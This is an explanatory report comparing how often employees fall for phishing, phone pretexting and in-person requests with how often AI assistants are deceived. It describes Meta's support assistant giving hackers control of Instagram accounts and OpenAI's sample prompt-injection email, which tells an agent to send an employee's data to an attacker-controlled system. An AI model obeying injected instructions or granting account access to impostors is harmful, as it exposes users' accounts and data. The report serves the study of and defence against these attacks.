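# How often employees fall for social engineering, and whether that is a fair standard for AI assistants

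## What social engineering is and what a success rate measures

Social engineering means getting a person or an AI assistant to do something harmful by deceiving or pressuring them, not by breaking a technical barrier. The attacker usually wants a password, a payment or a way into an account. Companies have long measured how often their staff fall for it, mostly by sending them harmless imitation scam emails. AI assistants now read email, handle money and reset accounts, and attackers try the same deceptions on them. Developers and researchers measure how often these attempts succeed.

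A simple request shows why the two are hard to compare. Someone contacts a support desk, claims to have lost access to an account, and asks for a new password, but the account belongs to somebody else.

In 2023, according to a lawsuit by the bleach maker Clorox, a hacker repeatedly got employees' passwords by calling the help desk that the IT company Cognizant ran for Clorox and asking for them (Insurance Journal, 2025). In one transcript, the caller says, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," and the clerk offers to provide one without asking for an employee number or a manager's name. Clorox puts the damage at $380 million. Cognizant says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, that it performed them reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity.

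In spring 2026, other hackers made much the same request to Meta's AI support assistant. Meta had announced in March that the assistant would be able to reset passwords on Facebook and Instagram, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. In a video that circulated among hackers, one of them types "Just link my new email address", followed by the target's account name and an address the hacker controlled, and the request works. *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports, from Meta's filing with the state of Maine, that intruders got into 20,225 Instagram accounts whose owners had not switched on two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone).

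The twenty thousand accounts in the assistant's case and the few phone calls in the clerks' case are counts of successes, so they don't show whether the assistant was easier to fool. To compare the two, we would also need to know how many callers the clerks turned away and how many requests the assistant refused.

It is also unclear whether anybody was fooled. Maxie Reynolds, a social engineering expert with no part in the Clorox case, told reporters that if the callers only had to ask, "that's not social engineering" but negligence. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) similarly wrote that the Meta attack barely qualified as an attack on the AI model, and that the mistake was connecting a support bot to a process that allowed account takeover. Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in separate code let the reset link go to an address not on file. *Meta confirms thousands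 of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security, 2026) nevertheless describes hackers who repeatedly tricked the chatbot. Meta has an obvious interest in its explanation, but it is plausible. If it is right, the accounts were lost because a check was missing, though a more suspicious assistant might still have saved them.

The definition above covers both cases because the hackers claimed accounts that were not theirs, however little effort the lie took. But testing an AI model alone can give quite different results from testing it with the checks around it. The same is true of testing a clerk with and without a computer system that refuses to issue a password until the caller proves their identity.

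### The forms it takes

The glossary entry *social engineering* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several definitions. Some cover only tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password. Others also include fraud and unauthorized access. The broader definitions are more useful here because an AI assistant can do damage without revealing anything, for example by sending a payment.

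Phishing is social engineering through a message that poses as a legitimate one. For example, an employee gets an email, apparently from the personnel department, about a change to the vacation policy. The link leads to a copy of the company's login page, and whatever the employee types there goes to the attacker. The false story in the message, here the change to the vacation policy, is called the lure. In a phishing simulation, the organisation sends its employees a harmless version of such an email to see who acts on it.

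Pretexting is social engineering under an invented identity or situation, often by phone. In *Scam (increasingly) likely*, Stephanie Carruthers, who runs mock attacks for IBM's clients, gives Kosinski an example. Many employees have learned never to give a password over the phone, so Carruthers tells them that giving it to her would not be secure. She asks them to enter it instead on a website, which she controls.

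Help-desk impersonation is pretexting that exploits the relationship between employees and IT support. The attacker can pose as a locked-out employee to the help desk, as in the Clorox case, or as the help desk to an employee. Scattered Spider, the group that Clorox blames, does both, according to Alston Privacy's *CISA and FBI Joint Update on Scattered Spider*, a law firm's summary of a government advisory. In the advisory, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) say the group targets large companies and the help desks they contract.

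An AI assistant is a language model that answers users. When it can also act, for example by sending email or paying a bill, it is an agent. Meta's assistant could recover accounts itself, not just explain how, so its mistakes caused people to lose their accounts.

AI agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack with no exact human counterpart. The attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that looks like a routine follow-up on a company restructuring. Further down, the attacker claims that the reader's "assistant tool" has full authorization to retrieve employee profiles, and asks the assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system" that the attacker controls. The user has asked only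 for help with the day's email, and may never learn that the agent sent the data if it obeys.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likens prompt injection to phishing and specifies that the misleading instructions come from a third party, neither the user nor the AI. The Meta case doesn't fit that definition because the hackers talked to the assistant directly, as its users. It is closer to help-desk impersonation, with an AI in place of the help-desk employee. OpenAI also compares AI agents to human support staff, saying that both work for an employer while outsiders keep trying to mislead them, and that some of those outsiders will succeed.

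### Numerators and denominators

A success rate is the number of times the deception worked (the numerator) divided by the number of times it could have worked (the denominator). Both numbers can vary a good deal depending on what researchers choose to count.

The most familiar rate is the click rate. Dawkins and Jacobs (2023), in *NIST Phish Scale User Guide*, define it as the number of people who clicked the link in a simulated phishing email divided by the number of people the organisation sent it to. They warn that it offers only "a single point of insight", partly because some phishing emails are harder to recognise than others. Their guide provides a method for rating that difficulty.

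A phishing success rate can count many actions besides clicking. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a study inside one large organisation, recorded whether employees opened the email, clicked, replied, entered data or reported it. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (2021), a review of how organisations assess their training, also lists downloading an attachment, and clicking again after clicking in an earlier campaign. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) separates clicks from "dangerous actions", such as letting an attached document run the small programs inside it.

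An invented campaign shows how much the choices matter. A company sends each of its 500 employees two simulated phishing emails a month apart, 1,000 in all. Both link to a copy of the company's login page. Anyone who enters a password there gets a request on their phone to approve a login, and approving it would let a real attacker in. The staff open 400 of the emails and click the link in 120. They enter a password in 30 cases and also approve the login in 12 of those.

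Some employees are counted more than once. The 400 openings come from 290 employees, the 120 clicks from 100, and the 30 passwords from 28. Twelve different people approve a login.

| What counts as success | Per email sent (1,000) | Per email opened (400) | Per employee (500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the email | 40% | – | 58% |
| Clicking the link | 12% | 30% | 20% |
| Entering a password | 3% | 7.5% | 5.6% |
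| Approving the login | 1.2% | 3% | 2.4% |

A firm that sells security training could truthfully tell the company's board that staff clicked a link in 30% of the emails they read, and the head of IT could just as truthfully reply that 1.2% of the emails would have let an attacker in.

Which figure to use depends on what one wants to know. Emails sent is a sensible denominator for measuring the company's exposure to a batch of phishing emails, since an email that nobody opens does no harm. It is a poor one for measuring how well people tell fake messages from real ones, because the 600 emails they never looked at count as resisted. This matters for AI because an agent told to go through an inbox reads every email, so its "sent" and "opened" counts are the same. Part of any difference between its rate and the 12% therefore comes from emails that people never opened, not from how well they spot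 fakes.

Researchers usually count openings with a tracking pixel, an invisible image that notifies the sender when the mail program loads it. Some mail settings block images, so some openings go uncounted. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) sent its test email only to participants whose settings let the pixel through. If blocked images hid 100 of the 400 openings in the invented campaign, the 120 clicks would appear to be 40% of opened emails instead of 30%.

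The per-employee column also depends on how many emails each person gets. If clicks fell on employees at random, with a 12% chance per email, about 23% of them would click at least once in two emails (1 − 0.88²). The campaign's figure is 20%, because 20 people click both times. With ten emails each, the per-employee figure would probably be much higher, even if nobody had become more gullible. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using one email to one employee in one campaign as its unit of analysis. It also records clicking and reporting as separate outcomes, since an employee can click on an email and then report it.

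For phone attacks, the natural unit is the conversation, and the measure is the compliance rate, which is the share of targets who carry out the harmful request. A clerk who believes the caller but insists on a callback has failed to notice the attack but has not complied. Repeated attempts complicate this rate too. If an attacker calls one help desk ten times and gets one reset, the attack worked in 10% of conversations but against 100% of the help desks tried.

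### The same choices in tests of AI

Tests of AI systems report an attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wants or the share of targets for which it does so within a stated number of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note that these rates usually count goals, not individual attacks, and that researchers differ in how many tries they allow per goal. Some allow one try, while others allow hundreds and count the attack as a success if any try works. They liken comparing the two to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

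The tester may also learn between tries. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the approach based on how the target responded to earlier versions. For example, a caller might drop a story that the last clerk did not believe. A success rate from a fixed list of messages gives little idea of how well a persistent attacker would do, and most phishing simulations are closer to a fixed list than to an adaptive attack.

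A person or program then has to decide whether the attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks on two AI systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and an automatic judge scores each system with 80% accuracy. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. Figures for people have the same weakness. For data protection reasons, the company in *Phishing in Organizations* did not record whether the passwords that staff entered were valid, so a suspicious employee who typed nonsense would look the same as one who entered a real password.

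Employees can also achieve a low rate by refusing legitimate requests along with fraudulent ones. A clerk who refuses every password reset has a compliance rate of zero but can't help anyone who is really locked out. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* therefore lists a false positive rate, the share of employees who report a legitimate email as phishing. An organisation can calculate it only if its exercise includes legitimate emails.

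### Baselines and standards

Suppose all this is settled and we have a sound figure, such as employees clicking links in 12% of simulated phishing emails. That figure is a baseline, a measurement of what people do that other results can be compared against. A standard is a level that a system must reach to be acceptable, and we need an argument to treat a baseline as one. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a related line between descriptive statements and evaluative claims. If we report that 65% of patients in a trial survived on one treatment and 40% on another, we are describing the trial, but calling the first treatment superior is a judgement, since side effects or cost might count against it.

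The two cases at the start are much more about standards than baselines. Clorox says Cognizant's clerks should have checked who was calling. A survey showing that half of all help desks hand out passwords just as freely might help Cognizant in court, but it would hardly show that the clerks did their job. Meta switched its tool off and promised to repair the email check before relaunching it. That holds the assistant to the rule that it must not send a reset link to an address that is not on file, however often hackers succeed against human support staff.

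Comparing people with AI assistants raises two questions. The first is how their rates compare when the deception, the numerator and the denominator are the same, or nearly the same. The second is whether the human rate is good enough to be the standard. An assistant could match the clerks exactly and still be unacceptable, because the clerks were giving passwords to anyone who phoned. It could also be far more gullible than any clerk and do little harm, if it can only send a reset link to the address already on file.

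## How often employees click on simulated phishing emails

In 2023, the hospital system UC San Diego Health sent thousands of its staff a fake IT security notice about a suspended Outlook account, and 1.8% clicked the link. Another fake email, about the vacation policy, got clicks from 30.8%. Both figures are click rates per email sent, from the same workforce in the same year, so a difference in how the rates were calculated can't explain the gap. Whether an AI assistant counts as being as careful as an employee therefore depends on which rate is used for the employee.

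### The UC San Diego Health trial

Both figures come from a trial of anti-phishing training reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025). A hospital sent 19,789 full-time employees, including doctors, nurses and office staff, one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. It used ten different emails in four different orders so that the researchers could separate the effect of an email from the effect of the month. Clicking the link counted as a failure.

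The hospital randomly divided the staff into five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw an ordinary error page, while those in the other four groups immediately saw training material. One group got a page of tips and another got an interactive exercise with questions. The last two groups got versions of these based on the email they had just fallen for.

| Story in the email | Clicked | Emails sent |
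|---|---|---|
| Outlook account reset | 1.82% | 4,931 |
| Problem with a login account | 1.85% | 12,720 |
| Open enrolment for benefits | 7.62% | 14,691 |
| Shared Microsoft document | 8.99% | 15,683 |
| Medical document on OneDrive | 9.20% | 18,438 |
| Document to sign on Docusign | 9.63% | 23,526 |
| Building evacuation | 10.33% | 17,359 |
| Traffic or parking ticket | 18.60% | 17,676 |
| New dress code | 27.65% | 4,954 |
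| Change to vacation policy | 30.80% | 17,923 |

The average click rate, weighted by the number of emails, is about 12.7%. It depends as much on the mix of stories in the emails as on the staff. If the hospital had left out the three most successful emails, the average would have been about 8%, with no change in staff behavior.

The clicks were spread across many employees. After the first month, 9.7% of employees had clicked at least once, and after the eighth month 56% had. About a quarter clicked at least twice, but only 3.5% did so four times or more, and one person failed all eight tests. Hundreds of employees avoided the first seven emails and then clicked on the eighth, so an attacker can benefit from continuing to try.

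### Grading a lure

The Phish Scale, a method described in Dawkins and Jacobs's guide for NIST, may help explain why the vacation email drew so many more clicks than the Outlook one. It grades, in two steps, how hard a phishing email is to spot.

The grader first counts the cues that could give the email away, such as spelling mistakes, a sender's address that doesn't match the sender's name, a badly copied logo or a threatening deadline. The grader then rates "premise alignment", which is how well the story fits the recipient's working life. An email scores higher if it imitates a real workplace process, matters to the recipient's job, fits something else going on at the time, or seems likely to have consequences if ignored. It loses points if staff have recently had training or warnings about that kind of story. An email with few cues and a close fit is rated very difficult to recognise,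 and one with many cues and a poor fit goes in the easiest class.

On this scale, the vacation email probably scores well on fit, because vacation matters to all employees and HR departments do send notices about it. The suspended account email would probably lose points for earlier training, because security courses often use that example. These ratings are partly guesswork because the hospital's contract with Proofpoint, the security company that supplied the emails, barred the researchers from publishing them, so outsiders can't count the cues. The open enrolment email was also about benefits, but it got only a quarter as many clicks per recipient as the vacation email. It may have been clumsier or sent at the wrong time of year.

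An email's difficulty grade is useful only if someone assigns it before the email goes out. If a company grades an email as difficult because many people clicked on it, the grade adds no information beyond the click rate.

### What training changes

Training made little difference compared with the choice of lure. Across the ten emails, employees in the four training groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. That difference is statistically significant (the odds of failing were 9.5% lower), but the gap between the weakest and strongest lures was 29 points. The effect of training also varied by email. On the login email, 3.4% of the control group clicked, compared with about 1.1% in the trained groups. On the vacation email, 31.0% of the control group clicked, and rates in the trained groups ranged from 29.9% to 32.0%.

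The hospital also makes all its staff take a security course once a year. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken it and how often they clicked. They had no group that skipped the course, so this suggests either that its effect lasts all year or that it had little effect to begin with. Earlier research found that scores on security quizzes drop back within months of a course, which makes it more likely that the course had little effect.

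One reason for the weak results is that few employees read the training material. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who were given one but didn't finish it. This may be because conscientious people are more likely both to finish exercises and to avoid phishing links. The researchers doubt that this is the whole explanation, because employees who finished a plain page of tips did no better afterwards than those who closed it without finishing. But finishing the page took only one click on a button at the bottom, while finishing the exercise meant answering every question, so finishing the exercise may be a better sign of conscientiousness.

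In a 15-month experiment at a large logistics, transport and finance company, by contrast, the employees given training clicked more often. *Phishing in Organizations* reports that the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees between July 2019 and October 2020, and showed half of the employees a training page whenever they failed. The half with training clicked 3,593 times (roughly 6.1% of emails) and the half without it 3,087 times (5.2%). In a later questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe. The researchers suggest that the training created a false sense of security, but 151 complete questionnaires are weak evidence for that explanation. The training was voluntary in both workplaces, in that people could close the page, and it changed the click rate by less than two percentage points in each.

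Warnings on the emails reduced clicks far more. The same company put a banner saying that the email looked suspicious on the simulated phishing emails of two thirds of the participants. Employees without a banner clicked on about 10% of their emails (3,964 clicks). Those with a short banner clicked on 3.6%, and those with a longer one that listed reasons clicked on 3.3%. The company put these banners only on its tests and not on other suspicious mail, so some employees may have worked out that a banner meant an exercise.

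Yeng, Fauzi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, tried to influence people before they received a phishing email instead of afterwards. They invited about 830 staff at a large Norwegian hospital to fill in a questionnaire. A random half of the questionnaires contained a message designed to make people uncomfortable about knowing the risks of phishing and clicking anyway. They then sent everybody a single phishing email. Of those who had seen the message, 44% clicked (14 of 32), compared with 65% of those who had filled in the ordinary questionnaire (22 of 34) and 53% of the 753 who had not taken part. Only 66 people were in the randomised comparison, and a test across the three groups found no significant difference, so the study provides little evidence about the message's effect. Overall, 53% of the 819 hospital employees clicked, far above any rate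 in San Diego.

### Why published rates run from about 1% to over 50%

The lowest figures come from the security industry. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the telephone company's annual survey of security incidents, puts the median click rate in tests by phone call and text message 40% above the median for email, at 2% compared with 1.4%. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, an announcement by a company that supplied some of the data, quotes both rates from page 50 of the full report. The comparison rests on only 35 campaigns outside email, and Verizon's team wrote that they "struggled to find companies" that run such tests.

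| | Employees | Emails each | Click rate per email | Clicked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | – | – | 1.4% (median campaign) | – |
| *Phishing in Organizations* | 14,733 | 8 | 5.7% | 32% |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | 8 | 12.7% | 56% |
| Yeng and colleagues | 819 | 1 | 53% | 53% |

Verizon's figure is a median over campaigns, while the others are averages over emails, but that can't explain much of the gap between them. The median simulation in San Diego fooled about 10% of its recipients, seven times Verizon's figure.

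The difficulty of the lure could account for nearly all of the difference in reported rates. If the San Diego staff had received only notices about suspended accounts, their reported rate would have been close to Verizon's median. Companies may also avoid their most effective lures because these upset people. The logistics company planned a ninth email imitating a message from the chief executive, but cancelled it after it caused confusion.

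Click rates also depend on which employees are counted. Ho and colleagues left out part-time staff, shared accounts and anyone who had not logged in during the study, since people who never read their email can't fall for a phishing message. The logistics company included field workers' team leaders who had an email account but rarely used a computer. Software can also add false clicks. Microsoft's email system follows links to check whether they are dangerous. For two months of the San Diego study, the researchers had to remove clicks from Microsoft's machines that would otherwise have been attributed to employees.

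The 5.7% at the logistics company also averages employees who saw banners on the phishing emails with those who didn't. The third without banners clicked on about 10% of the emails, close to the San Diego average. On this comparison, the results of the two largest studies are much closer than their headline figures, although the studies used different emails and the agreement could be luck.

All of these rates measure how people respond to emails that reach them, and organisations usually switch off their own email filters so that the test emails get through. UC San Diego Health got this setting wrong for one part of the control group in each of two months, and Microsoft's filter quarantined nearly all the test emails sent to those groups. Their click rate per email sent would therefore have been near zero. The Norwegian hospital's provider flagged the test email as spam in a trial run, then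 changed the system to let it through.

Employees' click rates still matter when a filter screens their email. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran 3,949 of their phishing emails past a German university's commercial filter, and it flagged one. Most of these emails were individually written, whereas Proofpoint's were templates from a library, which a filter has a fair chance of recognising. The filter therefore removes mostly crude emails, and a test that bypasses it gives a reasonable idea of how staff handle the emails that get through, provided the test emails are as good.

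Companies that sell training also have an interest in the results. They look best if the click rate is high before a customer signs and low a year later, and they often supply the emails for both measurements. If a company had started with the vacation email in San Diego and ended with the Outlook one, the click rate would have fallen from 30.8% to 1.8%, a 94% improvement, even if nobody had learned anything. A company can produce this kind of result unintentionally if its later emails are easier to recognize as phishing and it keeps no untrained group for comparison. Ho and colleagues say such groups are rare both in research and in practice. The San Diego and logistics trials therefore deserve more weight than a vendor's before-and-after chart, even one that covers far more employees.

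### From a click to a password

Clicking a phishing link seldom causes a breach by itself. A click can be enough when a malicious page installs software as soon as it opens, but more often the attacker still needs the employee's password, and sometimes a second proof of identity. Ho and colleagues recommend hardware security keys, and password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site. Both protect employees even when a phishing email has fully deceived them.

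The San Diego study recorded only clicks. The study at the logistics company also recorded dangerous actions, which were submitting a password or enabling an attachment's macros (the small programs inside it). Employees took a dangerous action in response to 4.1% of all emails, and a quarter of employees did so at least once in 15 months. The number of dangerous actions was 73% of the number of clicks, so it appears that nearly three in four people who click go on to take a dangerous action.

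That figure is too high because of how the researchers counted clicks. Three of the eight emails had an attachment instead of a link. The company could tell when someone enabled the macros but not when someone only opened the document, so the researchers set the number of clicks for these emails equal to the number of dangerous actions. If the attachments produced three eighths of the dangerous actions, in line with their share of the emails, the true figure for links is about 63%. It could be lower, since nobody checked whether the passwords were real.

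Even 63% would mean that most people who click on a link to a fake login page then try to log in. That is plausible, since someone who believes the email enough to click has little reason to stop at a familiar page. But the figure may not apply to other lures. Someone who clicks on a fake parking ticket out of curiosity may well leave when asked for a password.

What happens after an employee clicks also depends on how quickly colleagues report the email. At the logistics company, about 10% of the reports of a simulated phishing email came in within five minutes of its delivery, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. In a real attack on many employees at once, that could give the security team time to remove the email from other inboxes before most people had read it. Among employees who took the dangerous action and saw no training page to alert them, about 6% reported the email immediately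 afterwards. The click rate counts these employees as failures, although their reports would be very useful to a security team.

### Whether AI-written lures catch more people

Most of these tests used emails written by people. Language models can now write them, and might raise employees' click rate by writing a more convincing message to everybody, or by looking up each recipient and writing them a personalized message. Personalized phishing like this is called spear phishing, and it used to take an attacker a lot of work per victim.

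There is little sign that general phishing emails work better when AI writes them. Czybik and colleagues tested two such emails, sending each to more than 2,000 university employees. A survey invitation written by GPT-4o got clicks from 3.7%, and a password reset written by a human got clicks from 4.1%. Given the San Diego results, it is hard to attribute anything to authorship when the two emails used different stories. A better reason to expect AI and human emails to do equally well is *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, which had about 9,000 participants. By Czybik's summary, the AI-written emails in that study could match those written by humans.

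Personalisation makes a clearer difference. In the same experiment, a chain of language models searched the web for information about each of 3,310 employees, summarised what it found, chose a plausible sender and wrote an email. These emails cost about three cents each and had a click rate of 10.0%. A senior security researcher researched and wrote emails by hand for 100 other employees, with five minutes for research and two for writing. Those emails had a click rate of 24.2%.

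The paper reports that the click rate for AI-personalised emails was 2.74 times the rate for generic ones, while *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, one of the institutes involved, gives 2.4 times. Both figures are probably too high, because the personalised emails could go only to people with some public information online, while most of the generic ones went to people with none. The researchers did send generic emails to 600 people who had such information, and their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% depending on the group, or about 6% on average. Compared with that average, personalisation multiplied the click rate by roughly 1.8. It made almost no difference for the people with the most information online, apparently because the models paraphrased the details away and wrote vaguer emails.

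*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. Fully automated emails got clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as emails by human experts, and a mixture of the two got 56%. The control group's rate was 12%. The jump from 12% to 54% doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the human experts' emails did just as well and the control messages were arbitrary phishing emails, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the paper. The study had 101 participants, about 25 per group, which is too few to rule out a sizeable difference between the AI and the experts in either direction.

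The two experiments produced different results on whether AI matches a skilled human, possibly because they used different models. To maintain secrecy and privacy, Czybik and colleagues used small models that run on a single graphics card and are far weaker than the best models of 2026. They had also told staff to expect a phishing exercise. For both reasons, their 10% figure is best read as a minimum for what an attacker could achieve at that university.

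These results don't show that employees in general now click more than they used to. The German university's own tests in 2024, before the experiment, had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, higher than the rate for either generic email in the experiment. In Verizon's data, which end in November 2025, attackers got in by phishing in 16% of breaches, the same share as a year earlier. If attackers switch to cheap personalised emails, template tests will understate how often staff fall for the phishing they receive, perhaps by half.

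## How often employees comply with impersonators by phone and in person

An impostor on the phone can pose as IT support and call an employee, or pose as an employee and call IT support. Fake support staff usually ask for something employees aren't allowed to give any caller, such as a password. A fake employee usually asks for a password reset, a normal request that the help desk should refuse only because the caller is an impostor. In several tests of employees by auditors and researchers, overall compliance with fake support calls ranged from about 5% to 71%. Most of the evidence on help desks comes from professional testers' recollections and from lawsuits.

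### False calls from IT support

The best-known figures come from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In each of 2001, 2004 and 2007, its auditors phoned about 100 IRS employees and asked them to change their password to one the caller suggested. In the two later audits, the callers posed as help-desk staff fixing a network problem and also asked for the username, which a caller would need along with the password to log in. TIGTA's *While Progress Has Been Made, Managers and Employees Are Still Susceptible* (2005) reports that 71 of 100 employees agreed in 2001 and 35 of 100 in 2004. Its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2007) reports that 61 of 102 agreed in 2007.

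The IRS forbids staff to share a password with anyone, whatever that person's position, and makes them acknowledge this rule every year. The 35 employees who complied in 2004 gave various reasons. Some had never heard of this kind of trick. Some were having network problems, so the call made sense. Others looked for the caller's invented name in the agency's address book, failed to find it, and changed the password anyway. Others hesitated until their managers told them to go ahead. Once the auditors revealed the test, some employees admitted they had known they shouldn't share a password. The compliance rate therefore includes some people who suspected something but complied anyway.

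The rate fell to 35% in 2004, which TIGTA described as an improvement of about 50%, and then climbed most of the way back. The IRS had been working on security awareness, but timing may also have helped. The auditors made their calls in December 2004, and the IRS had held a Computer Security Awareness Week from November 29 to December 3. If staff were unusually alert that month, the 35% rate reflects how people behave shortly after a reminder, and the 60% to 71% in the other years is closer to what an attacker would find on an ordinary day.

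IRS rules required employees to report such calls, according to Journal of Accountancy's *TIGTA* (2007). But only eight of the 102 employees called in 2007 contacted the inspector general's office or IRS security to check on the caller, according to CBS News' *Official*. At least 33 of the 41 who refused therefore told neither office, and a real attacker could have kept calling for some time after the first refusal.

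In the Senate Finance Committee's memo to reporters, *Baucus Concerned With Computer Security Violations at IRS*, a spokeswoman applied the 60% to the whole agency and concluded that almost 60,000 of its 100,000 employees and contractors were vulnerable. About 100 phone calls can't support that conclusion. In 2004, at least, the auditors used their judgement instead of random selection to decide whom to call among 68,083 employees outside the IT and security departments. They chose 100 people to match the earlier test and to finish the calls within a day or two.

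### How long a warning lasts

In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues tested how quickly a warning wears off at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. They had four students phone 48 researchers in one university building on a single Monday. The caller said that the researcher's PC was sending out spam, that this was nothing to be ashamed of, and that three other people had had the same problem fixed that morning. The caller then asked the researcher to visit a website, enter their employee number, download and run a program, and read out a completion code.

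One or two weeks earlier, some staff had received a leaflet about phone scams and a card holder telling them to verify all requests. Among those who got no warning, 12 of 26 (46%) ran the program. Only 1 of the 11 warned one week earlier (9%) did so, but 6 of the 11 warned two weeks earlier (55%) did.

The study included too few people to establish that a warning lasts between one and two weeks. If one more person in the one-week group had complied, its rate would have doubled to 18%. The paper reports a significant difference between that group and each of the others (p = 0.03 and 0.02), but Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for groups this small, gives p-values of about 0.06 in both cases.

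The way the researchers formed the groups is also a problem. They picked departments at random and meant to warn about two thirds of the staff, but they counted people as warned only if they remembered the material when asked after the call. Only 22 of the 48 did, rather than the expected 32 or so, so the "unwarned" group probably includes about ten people who had received the leaflet and forgotten it. People who remember a leaflet may also be more careful in general, which would make the warning look more effective than it was. But the six people who complied after two weeks all remembered the warning, so forgetting can't explain why they complied.

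### Recorded calls to 3,000 phones

*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger test with a much lower rate. An automatic dialler called 3,000 work phones at Arizona State University during one working week in 2017. A recorded message, supposedly from the IRS or from a university payroll office that didn't exist, told the listener to press 1 to speak to someone. A second recording then asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number, and 148 people (4.9%) entered at least one digit.

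Some people may have made up those digits. For ethical reasons, the researchers recorded only that somebody had pressed a key. They then asked people whether the call had convinced them, and subtracted the 37 who said no. That left 111 people, or 3.7%, as "possibly tricked".

Most of the calls reached voicemail, so the 4.9% is a rate per phone dialled, not per conversation. Of the 256 people who pressed 1 to continue, 148 (58%) entered digits. This overstates gullibility, because most people who recognised the scam had already hung up. The rate among everyone who listened to the message lies between 4.9% and 58%. If 600 people heard it, for example, the rate was about 25%.

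As with simulated phishing emails, the story made a large difference. Messages claiming to be from the payroll office, about withheld pay or a bonus, possibly tricked 39 of 600 people, while comparable messages claiming to be from the IRS possibly tricked 3 of 600. Many of those who explained why they didn't believe the IRS message said that the IRS doesn't make such calls. By then the IRS and the press had been warning about this scam for years.

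The most successful version, which possibly tricked 31 of 300 people, was a payroll message with the caller's name displayed as "W-2 Administration", after the US wage tax form. The same message without the name possibly tricked 21 of 300. According to the paper's abstract, a false caller ID had a significant effect, but the difference between these two versions was not significant in the paper's test (p = 0.15). The evidence that the choice of story matters is much stronger.

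### Asking for an office key in person

In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullee, Montoya and colleagues, 2015), 31 people playing the attacker visited 118 employees in their offices and asked for their office keys. The researchers had warned roughly half of the employees, chosen at random, about such tricks. Of the employees who got no warning, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37.0% of those who did. Half of the visitors claimed some authority, which made no significant difference to compliance. Some employees handed over a whole bunch, including their home and car keys, according to a University of Twente press release, *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017).

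Later accounts of the Twente experiments give different figures. *Experimental social engineering*, Bullee's (2017) doctoral thesis, reports that 58.6% of unwarned employees and 37.0% of warned ones gave up their keys, out of 162 people instead of the 118 reported in 2015. The 2015 percentages fit 45 of 72 unwarned employees and 17 of 46 warned ones. The thesis percentages fit 68 of 116 unwarned employees and the same 17 of 46 warned ones. Bullee seems to have added 44 unwarned employees, 23 of whom handed over their keys.

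The phone experiment also grew from 48 people to 92. In the thesis, 40% of unwarned employees and 17.2% of warned ones installed the software, compared with 46% of unwarned employees in the original paper. The original paper's overall rate, for warned and unwarned people together, was also 40% (19 of 48). The 17.2% probably covers only people who had received the warning shortly before the call. In a summary for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, Bullee gives the thesis's rates and adds that the warning's effect disappeared when more time passed.

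The university's press release lists 162 people in the phone experiment and "almost 200" in the key experiment. In the thesis, 162 is the number for the key experiment, so the press office probably mixed the two up. The thesis has better overall rates because its samples are larger. The counts in the original phone paper are small but more useful for judging the effect of waiting two weeks.

Employees are very bad at predicting their own behaviour in these situations. In a survey of Dutch academics that Bullee describes for CREST, nobody said they would install software for an unknown caller, and only 3% said they would hand their office key to a stranger. A company that estimated its risk from such a survey would conclude that it had almost none.

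### How precise the rates are

The table gives the main results with 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how far the true rate could be from the measured one through chance alone. The intervals use Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small groups. The counts in the key experiment are inferred from its percentages.

| Test | Complied | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS password change, 2001 | 71 of 100 | 71% | 61–79% |
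| IRS password change, 2004 | 35 of 100 | 35% | 26–45% |
| IRS password change, 2007 | 61 of 102 | 60% | 50–69% |
| Twente software, no warning | 12 of 26 | 46% | 29–65% |
| Twente software, warned one week before | 1 of 11 | 9% | 2–38% |
| Twente software, warned two weeks before | 6 of 11 | 55% | 28–79% |
| Twente office key, no warning | 45 of 72 | 62.5% | 51–73% |
| Twente office key, warned | 17 of 46 | 37% | 25–51% |
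| Arizona State recorded calls, any digit entered | 148 of 3,000 | 4.9% | 4.2–5.8% |
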